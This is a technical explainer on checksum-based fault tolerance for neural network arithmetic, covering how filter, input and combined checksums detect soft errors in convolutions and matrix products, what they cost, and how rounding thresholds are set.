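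In these solvers the matrix stays the same, so the program calculates its column sums only once. If the matrix is full, each round takes $n^2$ MACs and each check only about $2n$ operations. But many scientific matrices are sparse, with almost all entries zero. With five non-zero entries per row, a round takes $5n$ MACs and the same check adds about 40%. Schöll, Braun and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Sparse Matrix Operations*, reduced the overhead by checking small blocks of rows separately, which keeps the sums sparse too, and recalculating only the blocks that fail. Their overhead still ranged from 14% to 156%.

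The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is also linear, so checksums work for it too. Each stage uses the results of the one before, so an early error spreads. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2017) protected the transform against soft errors. *TurboFFT* (Wu and Cappello, 2024) does the same on GPUs, with an additional code that locates the error.

Newer software for ordinary matrix products is also designed for soft errors. *FT-BLAS* (2021) verifies the checksums during the calculation and can correct one error in each interval between checks, rather than one in the whole product. *Anatomy of High-Performance GEMM with Online Fault Tolerance on GPUs* (2023) presents a GPU method that both detects and corrects errors, whereas an earlier attempt could only detect them.

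### Why convolutions are a poor fit

Software can calculate a convolution as a matrix product. For the example layer, the first matrix has 128 rows, one for each filter, with 576 weights each. The second has 3,136 columns, one for each position in the feature map, and each column lists the 576 input values beneath the filter at that position. The product contains the 401,408 output values. ABFT should therefore work, and in terms of arithmetic it is cheap. For a result with $m$ rows and $k$ columns, the additional MACs amount to

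$$\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{mk}$$

of the original ones, or 0.8% for 128 × 3,136. With all the additions, the overhead is about 2%.

The overhead of checksums is much higher in practice. Hari and colleagues measured over 50% on GPUs, compared with about 20% for square matrices in earlier work. Zhao and colleagues found up to 61% on ordinary processors with a method whose developers had reported less than 1% for large square matrices.

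The shape of the matrices is part of the reason. The short side determines most of the overhead, so lengthening the other side hardly reduces it. A square result with as many numbers as the example layer's would need only 0.3% more MACs. Many layers are also smaller. With 1×1 filters, each output value takes only 64 MACs instead of 576, but the program still has to add it to both a row sum and a column sum. Those two additions alone are a 3% overhead.

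Software also divides matrix products into tiles that fit the chip's fast memory. One extra row can require another tile, and the running time then grows by a much larger percentage than the number of MACs. Another tile makes little difference in a matrix with thousands of rows, but it can add considerably to the running time in a matrix with 128.

Moving data also takes time. The sums have to sit next to the data so that one multiplication can process both, but the original matrices have no free row or column. Hari and colleagues' program therefore reserved larger matrices, copied the inputs into them, calculated the sums, multiplied, checked the result by reading it twice, and copied it back. Each number a checksum reads needs only one addition, so the chip spends much of the time waiting for memory. Storing the sums separately would avoid the copying, but the chip would then have to multiply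 them separately, which can take as long as the original product for some layer sizes. Reserving the space from the start would also avoid the copying, but it requires changes to the software that runs the network.

ABFT for matrix products also cannot be used when a convolution is not computed as a matrix product. Zhao and colleagues note that many accelerators slide the filters over the input directly, and that common software chooses between several methods for each layer, including Fourier transforms.

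Even where the software does use a matrix product, the checksums cannot detect errors that occur while the program builds the second matrix. In the example layer, this matrix has 1,806,336 entries built from only 200,704 input values, because neighbouring filter positions overlap and most values appear nine times. The program calculates the sums after building the matrix, so an error made during that step affects both the data and the sums. In the 2×2 example, suppose that the 7 in the second matrix becomes 15 during this step. The product is then 35, 22 and 75, 50, with row sums 57 and 125 and column sums 110 and 72. The sums calculated from the inputs are the same, so every check passes although two of the four results are wrong.

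## Checksums for a whole convolution

A checksum can also test a convolution directly, without treating it as a matrix product. The program compares sums over a layer's inputs and filters with sums over its outputs, so the check works however the software computes the convolution. In 2020, Hari and colleagues at Nvidia compared three such checks, all of which follow from the linearity of convolution.

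### Summing the filters, the inputs or both

For the filter checksum, the program adds up all the filters of a layer, weight by weight, to get one additional filter. The chip convolves the input with this filter as it does with the others. Summing the convolution formula over the filters gives

$$\sum_k Y[n,k,p,q]=\sum_{c,r,s}X[n,c,Up+r,Uq+s]\Big(\sum_k W[k,c,r,s]\Big)$$

The left side is the sum of all feature maps at one position, and the right side is the value of the additional feature map there. The program compares the two at every position.

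For the input checksum, the program adds up input values. Each weight meets a different input value at every position, so the program can add those input values first and multiply only once. For the weight in channel $c$, row $r$ and column $s$, this window sum is

$$\bar X[c,r,s]=\sum_{n,p,q}X[n,c,Up+r,Uq+s]$$

The window sums form a block of the same shape as a filter. Multiplying them by the weights of filter $k$ and adding the products gives the sum of everything that filter produces:

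$$\sum_{n,p,q}Y[n,k,p,q]=\sum_{c,r,s}\bar X[c,r,s]\,W[k,c,r,s]$$

Hari and colleagues also describe a version that sums the images in a batch into one additional image. With a batch size of 1, this would duplicate the whole computation.

The combined checksum multiplies the window sums by the summed filter, which gives the total of all outputs:

$$\sum_{n,k,p,q}Y[n,k,p,q]=\sum_{c,r,s}\bar X[c,r,s]\Big(\sum_k W[k,c,r,s]\Big)$$

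In a one-dimensional example, the input is [1, 2, 3, 4], the filters are [1, 0] and [2, 1], and each filter fits at three positions.

| Filter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| [2, 1] | 4 | 7 | 10 | 21 |
| Summed filter [3, 1] | 5 | 9 | 13 | 27 |

The summed filter produces 5, 9 and 13, which match the sums of the two feature maps at each position. For the window sums, the chip multiplies the first weight of every filter by 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, and the second weight by 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 9. Multiplying [6, 9] by the filters gives 6 × 1 + 9 × 0 = 6 and 6 × 2 + 9 × 1 = 21, the sums of the two feature maps. Multiplying [6, 9] by the summed filter gives 6 × 3 + 9 × 1 = 27, the total of all six outputs.

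Some software adds each filter's bias during the convolution, so the outputs include the bias but the checksums do not. Zhao and colleagues found it too slow to subtract the bias from every output and add it back after the check. Instead, they subtract the total bias, which the program can calculate in advance, from the sums of the outputs. In the example, biases of 10 and 20 change the outputs to 11, 12, 13 and 24, 27, 30. The sums at the three positions are then 35, 39 and 43, and subtracting 30 from each gives 5, 9 and 13 again.

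### Which errors each check detects

All three checks detect a single wrong result in the arithmetic. If the 7 becomes 15, the sum at the second position is 17 instead of 9, the sum of the second filter's outputs is 29 instead of 21, and the sum of all outputs is 35 instead of 27.

Errors in stored data are harder to detect. Suppose the 3 in the input becomes 11 before the convolution starts. The outputs are then 1, 2, 11 and 4, 15, 26, of which three are wrong. The summed filter processes the same damaged input and produces 5, 17 and 37. These equal the sums of the outputs at each position, so the filter checksum passes. Window sums calculated before the error still give an expected total of 27, while the outputs add up to 59, so comparing the totals reveals the error.

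Conversely, the input checksum misses a damaged weight, but the summed filter catches it. If the second filter becomes [2, 9], it produces 20, 31 and 42, which add up to 93. Multiplying the window sums by the damaged filter also gives 93, so the input checksum passes. The summed filter, calculated from the intact weights, predicts 5 at the first position, but the outputs there add up to 21. Only the combined checksum detects errors in both stored inputs and stored filters.

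Like the checksums for matrix products, the filter checksum misses errors that occur while the software copies the input into a matrix. The window sums catch these errors because they come from the original input.

The weights do not change after training, so the software that prepares a network for deployment can add up the filters once and store the result. The input and output sums depend on the image, so the chip has to calculate them for each one. Hari and colleagues did not pursue the input checksum further because it takes nearly as much computation at run time as the combined checksum and protects less.

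The window sums protect an input only from the moment the program calculates them. Hari and colleagues therefore suggest calculating them at the end of the previous layer, before the values go to memory.

The combined checksum reduces a whole layer to a single number, so errors can cancel. Away from the edges, an error in one input value changes the total by the size of the error times the sum of all weights for that channel. In the example this is 8 × (3 + 1) = 32, the difference between 59 and 27. If a channel's weights added up to zero, the total would stay the same and the check would pass. Arithmetic errors are less likely to cancel in the filter checksum, because it compares a separate sum at every position.

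### The cost for the example layer

The example layer has 128 filters, so one checksum filter adds 1,806,336 MACs, or 0.78%. The combined checksum adds 576 MACs, one for each weight of the summed filter. It also needs about 1.8 million additions for the window sums, because each of the 576 sums covers 3,136 input values.

| | Filter checksum | Input checksum | Combined checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
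| Additional MACs | 1,806,336 | 73,728 | 576 |
| Additions over the inputs | none | 1,806,336 | 1,806,336 |
| Additions over the outputs | 401,408 | 401,408 | 401,408 |
| Sums to compare | 3,136 | 128 | 1 |
| Detects errors in stored filters | yes | no | yes |
| Detects errors in stored inputs | no | yes | yes |

The filter checksum and the combined checksum each add about 2.2 million operations, slightly less than 1% of the layer's 231 million MACs. Almost all of the combined checksum's operations are additions.

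Marty, Yuki and Derrien (2018), in *Algorithm Level Timing Speculation for Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators*, had already derived the combined checksum and found a way to save most of the additions. Neighbouring windows overlap, so one sum can be computed from another. In the small example, the second sum is 6 − 1 + 4 = 9, where 6 is the first sum. In the example layer, the program adds up a full window of 3,136 values only once per channel. It gets each of the other eight sums by adding one row or column of 56 values and subtracting another. This takes 3,136 + 8 × 112 = 4,032 additions per channel instead of 28,224, and 258,048 for the whole layer instead of 1,806,336. With a stride of 2 there is less overlap, and only five of the nine sums can reuse an earlier one.

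In practice, the filter checksum requires more than one additional filter. The sum of 128 8-bit weights can take up to 15 bits, so Hari and colleagues split it across up to four 8-bit filters. Their software library was fastest when the number of filters was a multiple of eight, so they added four more filters filled with zeros. Eight additional filters would increase the MACs of the example layer by 6.25%. Across three image classifiers, the filter checksum increased the number of operations by less than 7% on average, and the combined checksum by less than 1%. Developers often remove unimportant filters from a network to make it faster, and Hari and colleagues suggest removing a few more to compensate for the checksum filters.

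Marty and colleagues wanted to run reprogrammable chips faster than their rated speed. Running a chip too fast causes the same kind of errors as running it at too low a voltage. Their accelerator divided a layer into tiles and checked each one. It discarded any tile that failed and recalculated it later at the normal speed. Lowering the clock speed and raising it again took less than 160 microseconds, while calculating a tile took between 100 and 3,300. The boards ran 17% to 36% faster with few errors, and the checking circuits took up at most 5.9% of a board's programmable logic.

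Protecting a whole accelerator takes more hardware than checking only its convolutions. *Strix* (2026), a protection scheme for neural network chips, increased the chip area of three designs by 8.7% to 20.7% and their power by 16.8% to 23.2%.

### Layers that are more expensive to check

Without the shortcut for window sums, the combined checksum takes

$$\frac{1}{K}+\frac{1}{C\,R\,S}$$

additions for each MAC in the layer. The inputs account for $1/K$ and the outputs for $1/(CRS)$. If the example layer had 1×1 filters, the additions for the outputs would rise from 0.17% to 1.6% of the MACs, and the total from 0.95% to 2.3%.

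The difference in running time can be much larger, because many 1×1 layers spend most of their time moving data. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (Kosaian and Rashmi, 2021) compares the number of operations a layer performs per byte with the number a chip can perform in the time it takes to move one byte. Nvidia's T4, a GPU for running trained networks, can perform 203 operations in that time in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. The example layer performs 342 operations per byte in that format, counting a MAC as two, so arithmetic limits its speed. With 1×1 filters it would perform only 42, and the multipliers would be idle most of the time while data moved. Reading the outputs again for a checksum would then directly slow the layer down.

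Kosaian and Rashmi use the idle multipliers for checking. A GPU divides a matrix product among many threads, which are small programs that run in parallel. In their method, each thread adds up the block of weights it has already loaded, multiplies its inputs by these sums and uses the products to check its own part of the result. This takes more arithmetic than one check for the whole layer but adds no memory traffic. The threads recalculate the weight sums every time because loading prepared sums would take longer. Repeating the multiplication in each thread was slower, partly because the second set of results took up registers, so fewer threads could run at once. Before deployment, the software times the thread checks and a whole-layer check on each layer and keeps the faster one.

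In a grouped convolution, filters from different groups multiply different input channels, so summing all the filters together would not give a valid checksum. Zhao and colleagues instead add up the filters within each group and stack the sums to form one checksum filter that covers all channels. With $G$ groups, this filter takes as many MACs as $G$ ordinary filters, so the overhead rises from $1/K$ to $G/K$. For the example layer, the overhead would be 1.6% with two groups and 25% with 32.

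A depthwise convolution, in which each filter covers a single channel, is the extreme case. It has as many groups as filters, so the checksum filter takes as many MACs as the whole layer.

Networks for microcontrollers often use depthwise layers. Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues, in *Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications* (2023), adapted the combined checksum to them by multiplying the window sums by the filters themselves and comparing the result with the total of the outputs. A depthwise layer with 64 channels, 3×3 filters and a 56×56 output takes 1,806,336 MACs. The window sums would take just as many additions if the program calculated each one separately. With the shortcut, they take 258,048, and adding up the outputs takes another 200,704. The total is still about 25% of the number of MACs, compared with less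 than 1% for the example layer.

Sharif and colleagues also simplified the check for fully connected layers, which multiply a matrix of weights by a single column of inputs. The row sums of a single column are the column itself, so checking them repeats the whole multiplication. Sharif and colleagues therefore use only the column sums of the weights, which they calculate in advance. For a layer with 576 inputs and 128 outputs, the check adds 704 MACs to the layer's 73,728. To prevent errors from cancelling, they multiply each row of weights by a chosen factor before adding, so that no column adds up to zero.

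### Finding and repairing the wrong feature map

The checks above only detect errors in a layer's output, but Zhao and colleagues developed checks that also correct them. They arrange the output as a table with one row for each image in the batch and one column for each filter, so that each cell is a whole feature map. They then sum over images or filters separately at each position in the feature maps.

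To find out which filter produced an error, the program uses two checksum filters. One is the plain sum of the filters. For the other, it multiplies each filter by its number before adding. Suppose the small example has a third filter, [1, 1]. At the second position, the three filters produce 2, 7 and 5. The plain sum of the filters is [4, 2], which gives 4 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 14, the same as 2 + 7 + 5. The numbered sum is

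$$1\cdot[1,0]+2\cdot[2,1]+3\cdot[1,1]=[8,5]$$

which gives 8 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 31, the same as 1 × 2 + 2 × 7 + 3 × 5.

If the 7 becomes 15, the plain sum of the outputs is 22, which is 8 too high, and the numbered sum is 47, which is 16 too high. An error of size $\delta$ in filter $j$ changes the plain sum by $\delta$ and the numbered sum by $j\delta$, so dividing the second difference by the first gives the filter's number. Here 16 / 8 = 2, so the error is in the second filter's output, and subtracting 8 restores the 7. Numbering the images in the same way identifies which image contains the error. The program does this separately at each position, so it can repair a feature map in which every value is wrong.

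Zhao and colleagues describe four schemes that can repair errors and a detection-only version of one of them. Checksum-of-checksum, the repair scheme that needs the least computation, convolves the plain sum of the images with the plain sum of the filters, then repeats this with the numbered versions of each. The column scheme convolves every image with the plain and numbered sums of the filters. The row scheme convolves the plain and numbered sums of the images with every filter. The full scheme combines the plain sums of the images with those of the filters, much as Huang and Abraham combined row and column sums.

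Their runtime formulas count how often each scheme convolves one image with one filter. An unprotected layer does this $N \times K$ times. Leaving out the additions, the formulas give the following overheads for the example layer:

| Scheme | Additional convolutions | Overhead, batch size 1 | Overhead, batch size 64 | Can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 1 | 0.78% | 0.01% | nothing |
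| Checksum-of-checksum | 3 | 2.3% | 0.04% | one feature map |
| Column | 2N | 1.6% | 1.6% | one filter's feature maps for several images |
| Row | 2K | 200% | 3.1% | several filters' feature maps for one image |
| Full | N + K | 101% | 2.3% | either of the last two patterns |

A single fault can damage many feature maps. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects that filter's feature map for every image in the batch, and the column scheme can repair this. A flipped bit in an input value affects every filter's feature map for that image, and repairing this requires the row or the full scheme.

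### Trying the cheapest repair first

The detection-only check runs on every layer. If it fails, the program first tries the checksum-of-checksum scheme, and if that also fails, it moves on to one that takes more computation.

The program detects many failed repairs because the calculated filter number is impossible. Suppose again that the 3 in the input becomes 11 after the program has calculated the sums. At the second position, the three filters now produce 2, 15 and 13 instead of 2, 7 and 5. The plain sum is 16 too high and the numbered sum 40 too high, which gives filter number 2.5, so more than one filter must be wrong. At the third position, the outputs are 11, 26 and 15 instead of 3, 10 and 7. The sums are 32 and 64 too high, which gives filter 2. If the program subtracted 32 there, the outputs would be 11, −6 and 15. All three would be wrong, but both sums would match again, so the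 program can detect the error only from the impossible filter number at the second position.

An error can also damage the checksums. If it damages the plain sum of the images, two of the three checksum-of-checksum tests fail and the one that uses the numbered images passes. Zhao and colleagues assume at most one fault per layer, since a layer takes so little time to run. Under that assumption the output must be correct, so the program discards the checksums.

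After the checksum-of-checksum scheme, the program either goes straight to the full scheme or tries the row scheme first (or the column scheme, which works the same way). Let $t_0$ be the time for checksum-of-checksum followed by the full scheme, $t_1$ the time if the row scheme succeeds instead, and $t_2$ the time if it fails and the full scheme has to follow. If a share $p_r$ of the errors damages a row and a share $p_c$ a column, trying the row scheme first is worthwhile when

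$$p_r(t_0-t_1) > p_c(t_2-t_0)$$

Zhao and colleagues estimate the ratio of $p_r$ to $p_c$ from the number of stored inputs and weights. For the example layer with 64 images, this ratio is about 174 to 1. They time each layer beforehand because the MAC count is a poor guide to running time. By that count, the row scheme would always be slower than the full scheme when there are more filters than images, but on their processors it was often faster. In their tests, the checksum-of-checksum scheme repaired fewer than 5% of the errors, partly because they deliberately damaged whole rows and columns.

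### Checks during training

During training, backpropagation works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. Each layer receives a correction value, or gradient, for every output. Convolving the inputs with these gradients gives the gradients for the weights, and convolving the filters with them gives the gradients for the previous layer. Both operations are linear, so Zhao and colleagues can protect them with sums of the output gradients. For example, convolving the inputs with the sum of the output gradients over all filters must give the sum of the weight gradients over all filters.

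The weights change at every training step, so the program has to recalculate the summed filter each time, which takes only 73,728 additions for the example layer. Zhao and colleagues did not test their method in training, because training usually takes place in a more stable environment and can absorb some errors over many steps. Gao, Hua and Chen (2026), in *V-ABFT*, are less optimistic about training large language models. Thousands of processors work on such a model for weeks, so some soft errors are practically inevitable, and the error from a single flipped exponent bit can spread through the whole model.

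### Repair or rerun

Systems that respond to a camera often process images one at a time or in very small batches. At a batch size of 1, the row scheme convolves two additional images with every filter, which takes 200% of the layer's MACs, and the full scheme takes 101%. Running the layer again takes only 100% and also works if several feature maps are wrong.

The column and checksum-of-checksum schemes need much less computation than a rerun, but with a single image they can repair only errors that affect one filter. Arithmetic errors often affect just one filter, while errors in stored inputs usually affect more. The example layer stores 200,704 input values and 73,728 weights, so if soft errors hit all stored values equally often, 73% of the errors would be in inputs.

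A rerun does not help if the input in memory is still damaged, so the program has to recalculate the previous layer as well. The row and full schemes can instead repair the output from sums calculated before the error. A damaged weight is easier to fix, because the program can reload it from the stored network.

Soft errors are so rare that rerunning a computation after one hardly affects average speed. But detection runs on every image, so Hari and colleagues focus on reducing its overhead. They also point out that nobody had shown that real hardware errors follow the simple patterns that checksums can correct. In the fault experiments of Libano and colleagues, most corrupted matrix products had several wrong numbers. Kosaian and Rashmi likewise limit their method to detection, because they consider noticing a dangerous error more important than recovering from it quickly.

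In later work on immediate repair, Gao and colleagues use numbered sums to locate and correct errors in matrix products without recalculating anything, assuming each row contains at most one error. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the calculated position approximate, so the method works best for large errors. It saves one repeated calculation per error, which is worthwhile only if errors are frequent, as on a deliberately overclocked chip, or if there is no time to rerun the slowest layer before the result is due.

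## When a checksum test gives the wrong answer

A checksum test gives the wrong answer if it passes a corrupted result (a missed error) or fails although no hardware error occurred (a false alarm). With integers, a properly built check never raises a false alarm, so only missed errors matter. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two sides of the check differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the designer has to decide how large a difference to accept.

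### Errors that cancel or come too early

In the one-dimensional example, the two filters produce 1, 2, 3 and 4, 7, 10, which add up to 27. Suppose a fault raises the 7 by 8 and lowers the 10 by 8. The total is still 27, so the combined checksum passes. The filter checksum catches the fault because it adds the two filters' outputs at each position, and the sum is 17 instead of 9 at the second position and 5 instead of 13 at the third. It misses errors only if they cancel at the same position, for example if the 2 becomes 10 and the 7 becomes −1. The input checksum would catch that pair because it adds up each filter's outputs separately, and the sums would be 14 instead of 6 and 13 instead of 21.

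Random errors rarely cancel. Suppose two random bits flip in the example layer's 32-bit outputs, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their errors cancel in the total only if the bits occupy the same position in their 32-bit values (probability 1/32) and flip in opposite directions (probability 1/2). The combined checksum therefore misses one such pair in 64. The filter checksum misses only those that are also at the same spatial position in different feature maps, about one in 200,000 of all pairs.

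Some checks lie between a single total and a full comparison. *FT-Transformer* (2025), which protects the attention step of language models, keeps eight sums for each row of a block of numbers, each covering every eighth number. Two errors in the same row can therefore cancel only if they are a multiple of eight positions apart.

A check also passes if the damage happened before the program calculated the sums. If the 3 in the input becomes 11 first, the window sums are 14 and 17 instead of 6 and 9. Multiplying them by the summed filter [3, 1] gives 59, which is also the total of the wrong outputs. Hari and colleagues tested the filter checksum, which does not protect the input, in a particle beam with on-chip error correction switched off. Some corrupted outputs passed the check, and the pattern of the errors suggested that the inputs had been damaged.

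### How many bits the sums need

Adding $n$ numbers makes the largest possible result $n$ times as large, which takes up to $\log_2 n$ more bits. Since each product takes up to 16 bits, the sums in the checks have these sizes:

| Sum | Bits needed | Example layer |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of the summed filter | $8+\log_2 K$ | 15 |
| One window sum | $8+\log_2(PQN)$ | 20 |
| One output value | $16+\log_2(CRS)$ | 26 |
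| All feature maps at one position | $16+\log_2(CRSK)$ | 33 |
| All outputs | $16+\log_2(PQNKCRS)$ | 44 |

A 32-bit register can hold the summed filter, the window sums and any output value that takes no more than 65,536 MACs. The last two sums need a 64-bit register, which could hold the total for a layer with 281 trillion MACs, over a million times as many as in the example layer. These figures assume unsigned numbers. With signed 8-bit numbers, no product exceeds 16,384, so the sum at one position stays below 1.21 billion and fits in 32 bits, though it might not with twice as many filters.

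When an ordinary integer register overflows, it wraps around to its lowest value. Both sides of the check wrap in the same way and still match, so the overflow causes no false alarm. But the check misses any error that changes a 32-bit sum by an exact multiple of $2^{32}$. Hari and colleagues mention wrapping as a fallback for layers too large for 64-bit sums, at some loss of coverage. A register that stops at its largest value instead of wrapping would cause false alarms, because the result would depend on the order of the additions.

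The filter checksum splits each summed weight across several 8-bit filters. A weight of 300, for example, equals 1 × 256 + 44, so one filter stores the 1 and another stores the 44. The chip convolves the input with both, multiplies the first result by 256 and adds the second.

### Rounding and the choice of a threshold

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A checksum adds the same products in a different order and rarely gives exactly the same result. The program therefore accepts any difference below a threshold.

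The traditional threshold assumes the worst case, in which all rounding errors have the same sign. Its formula multiplies the number of terms in a sum by the relative rounding error of the number format, and is valid only if this product is at most 0.01. For 4,096 terms, the product is about 0.0005 in the 32-bit format. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is common in machine learning, it is about 32, so the formula gives no usable threshold.

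Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the rounding differences instead. Khosla ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 bfloat16 matrices on one GPU and recorded the difference for every row, relative to the size of the numbers in the calculation. The difference exceeded 1.39 millionths in 1% of the rows, so a threshold at that level would raise about 41 false alarms per multiplication. The largest difference in a set of 500 fault-free multiplications was 2.68 millionths, and using that as the threshold would give roughly one false alarm per 500 multiplications. Khosla then fitted a curve to the largest differences and extrapolated to one false alarm per million multiplications, which gave a threshold of 3.14 millionths.

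Raising the threshold made the check less sensitive. A bfloat16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits for its magnitude and seven mantissa bits for its digits. Khosla flipped bits in finished products, and the check caught 152 of 200 single flips in the lower half of the exponent with a threshold of 2.68 millionths, but 138 with a threshold of 3.14 millionths. At the higher threshold, it caught 76% of all single exponent flips, short of the goal of 90%, and 78% of sign flips. It caught none of the flips in 600 trials on the lowest three mantissa bits. The extrapolation may also be too optimistic, because the largest difference in another 2,000 fault-free multiplications was 3.25 millionths, which exceeds the higher threshold and would have been a false alarm.

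Even one false alarm per million checks can be a lot. A network with 50 convolutional layers that processes 30 images a second performs 1,500 checks a second, so it would have a false alarm about every 11 minutes. At one million FIT, a real silent corruption occurs once in 1,000 hours, so there would be about 5,400 false alarms for each real error. Rerunning the layer on the same chip usually reproduces the same rounding and the same alarm. Hari and colleagues suggest rerunning it on a different processor, or letting the system decide whether it can skip the image. If false alarms are frequent, the system can adjust the threshold or switch to duplication.

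Adding all the row sums into a single total works poorly for floating-point numbers, because an error in one row has to stand out against the rounding errors of all the others. An earlier version of Khosla's check did this and detected none of the sign and mantissa flips in 1,800 trials. A version that compared each row separately caught 155 of 200 single sign flips. Some exponent flips also produced infinite or undefined differences, which the program's "greater than threshold" test did not count as errors. This lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points until Khosla corrected it.

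### Tighter thresholds

A threshold that adapts to the data can be tighter than one fixed value for all matrices. Gao and colleagues estimate the rounding error from the largest, smallest and average number in each row, which the program can find in a single pass. From these it calculates an upper limit for the variance, a measure of how widely the numbers spread:

$$\sigma^2 \le (\text{max}-\text{mean})(\text{mean}-\text{min})$$

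For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a mean of 3, the upper limit on the variance is (6 − 3) × (3 − 1) = 6, while the actual variance is 3.5. The program combines the means with these limits, then multiplies the result by a rounding factor that engineers measure once for each type of chip. To measure it, they run 100,000 fault-free multiplications, take the largest relative difference and add 20%.

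Gao and colleagues' thresholds were 7 to 20 times the actual rounding error in the 32-bit and 64-bit formats, and 48 to 158 times in bfloat16. An earlier probabilistic method gave thresholds 160 to 4,200 times the actual error. Gao and colleagues found no false alarms in 100,000 trials for each setting. In bfloat16, their check detected every flip in the four highest exponent bits for matrices of a typical size, but at most 20% of flips in the lowest exponent bit.

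Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* that, in bfloat16, a checksum can add little to a simpler check that no output exceeds the largest size its inputs and weights allow. In four language models, the simpler check detected 99% as many faults as the checksum method of Gao and colleagues, with 87% less overhead for the check itself. They suggest that the checksum thresholds may be similarly loose. The simpler check detected only 55% as many faults as the checksum in the part of a mixture-of-experts model that decides which sections of the network process each word, where small errors can change the decision.

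Checking the result before it is rounded also allows a tighter threshold. Chips usually add up bfloat16 products in a 32-bit register and round the total to 16 bits when they store it. According to Gao and colleagues, a check on the stored numbers has to tolerate relative differences of about one in a thousand, but a check on the 32-bit totals only about one in a million. Checking the totals normally requires a modified multiplication program. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, instead get 32-bit results from an unmodified library, check them and then round them. The extra memory traffic takes about 11% of the multiplication's time on an Nvidia H100 when each result has 4,096 terms, and 58% when it has 768. By the same formula, it would take 77% for the example layer's 576 terms.

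Injected errors can make these checks look better than they are. Khosla flipped bits in finished results, as did Altenbernd and colleagues. When Napolean and colleagues injected faults into the running totals on a GPU, the errors were often only 2% to 9% of a typical output. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), a checksum test on defective machines often flagged errors on one but few or none on the others. It may have missed errors that were smaller than the rounding tolerance or occurred outside the matrix products. Soft errors on healthy machines pose the same threshold problem.

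### Why the check has to come before rescaling and activation

Rescaling and activation are not linear, so a checksum has to test the raw totals before these steps. If the chip divides by 256 and rounds, two totals of 100 both become 0, but their sum of 200 becomes 1. A check after rescaling would therefore raise false alarms even in integer arithmetic unless it had a threshold.

GPU libraries make the raw totals hard to access because, for speed, they fuse the convolution, rescaling, bias and activation into one program. That program keeps each 32-bit total in a register and writes only the final 8-bit value to memory. If separate programs did these steps, the first would have to write all the totals to memory, 1.6 megabytes for the example layer instead of 0.4, and the checking and activation programs would both have to read them.

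Hari and colleagues propose adding up the totals inside the fused program, which then returns one extra number, the combined checksum. However, an error during rescaling or activation would come after this check and before the next layer's window sums, so neither layer's check would detect it. In a second design, the program performs rescaling and activation twice and calculates the next layer's window sums from the second copy. An error in either copy then makes the next layer's check fail, if that layer is also a convolution. Nvidia's library was closed, so Hari and colleagues could not modify it and estimated the speed of the first design by timing the additional work separately.

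Language models have the same problem. Their fast attention programs never store the product of the first matrix multiplication, so Napolean and colleagues cannot check it, and Altenbernd and colleagues left these multiplications out. *FT-Transformer* builds the check into the fused program and continues it through an exponential function. Because $e^{a+b}=e^a \times e^b$, the sum of the inputs predicts the product of the outputs, whereas ReLU has no such rule.

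### Winograd and Fourier convolutions

Some software uses faster methods that give the same outputs as sliding the filters over the input. The checksums remain valid, but a single fault can affect a different pattern of outputs.

Winograd convolution calculates neighbouring outputs together to save multiplications. For the input [1, 2, 3, 4] and the filter [2, 1, 1], sliding the filter gives 7 and 11 and takes six multiplications. Winograd's method takes four:

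$$(1-3)\times 2=-4,\quad (2+3)\times 2=10,\quad (3-2)\times 1=1,\quad (2-4)\times 1=-2$$

The factors 2 and 1 in the middle two products are (2 + 1 + 1) / 2 and (2 − 1 + 1) / 2, which the software can calculate in advance. The outputs are −4 + 10 + 1 = 7 and 10 − 1 − (−2) = 11.

If a fault changes the third product from 1 to 9, the outputs become 15 and 3. Their sum is still 18, so the combined checksum and the input checksum both pass. In the common two-dimensional version, which calculates four outputs of a 3×3 filter from 16 products, an error in any of 7 of the 16 products cancels this way. The filter checksum catches these errors because it compares each position separately. But the software usually transforms the input once for all filters, including the checksum filter, so an error in the transformed input passes the filter checksum. If that error affects one of the seven cancelling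 products, no check detects it.

Fourier convolution converts the input and the filters into frequencies, multiplies them and converts the result back. The intermediate values are usually floating-point numbers even if the inputs are integers, so the check needs a threshold to allow for rounding. An error in one frequency adds a wave to the whole feature map, such as 2, 0, −2, 0, repeated. Except at frequency zero, the wave adds up to zero over the full length of the transform, so a single total of the feature map can miss most or all of it. The filter checksum tests each position separately, so the wave doesn't cancel, but the error is spread thinly and each difference may be below the threshold.

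### Checks that ignore harmless errors

A strict integer check also flags errors that rescaling would have masked, such as the change in a total from 20,000 to 20,008. The program then repeats the work unnecessarily.

*ApproxABFT* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ignores small checksum differences in vision transformers, which are image classifiers built mainly from matrix products. It sets a separate limit for each matrix product, as high as the required accuracy allows. If it finds several errors that it cannot repair, it sets the suspect numbers to zero to reduce the damage in later layers. This method reduced computing overhead by 26% to 82% compared with a strict check.

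A limit on the total difference cannot distinguish one large error from many small ones. A difference of 800 may come from a hundred errors of 8, most of which disappear in rescaling, or from one error of 800, which changes an 8-bit output by about three steps. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) injected errors into language models and found that most parts tolerated either a few large errors or many small ones, but not a moderate number of medium-sized ones. Parts followed by a normalization step were much more sensitive. Normalization rescales a group of values using their average and spread, so a single large error distorts all of them.

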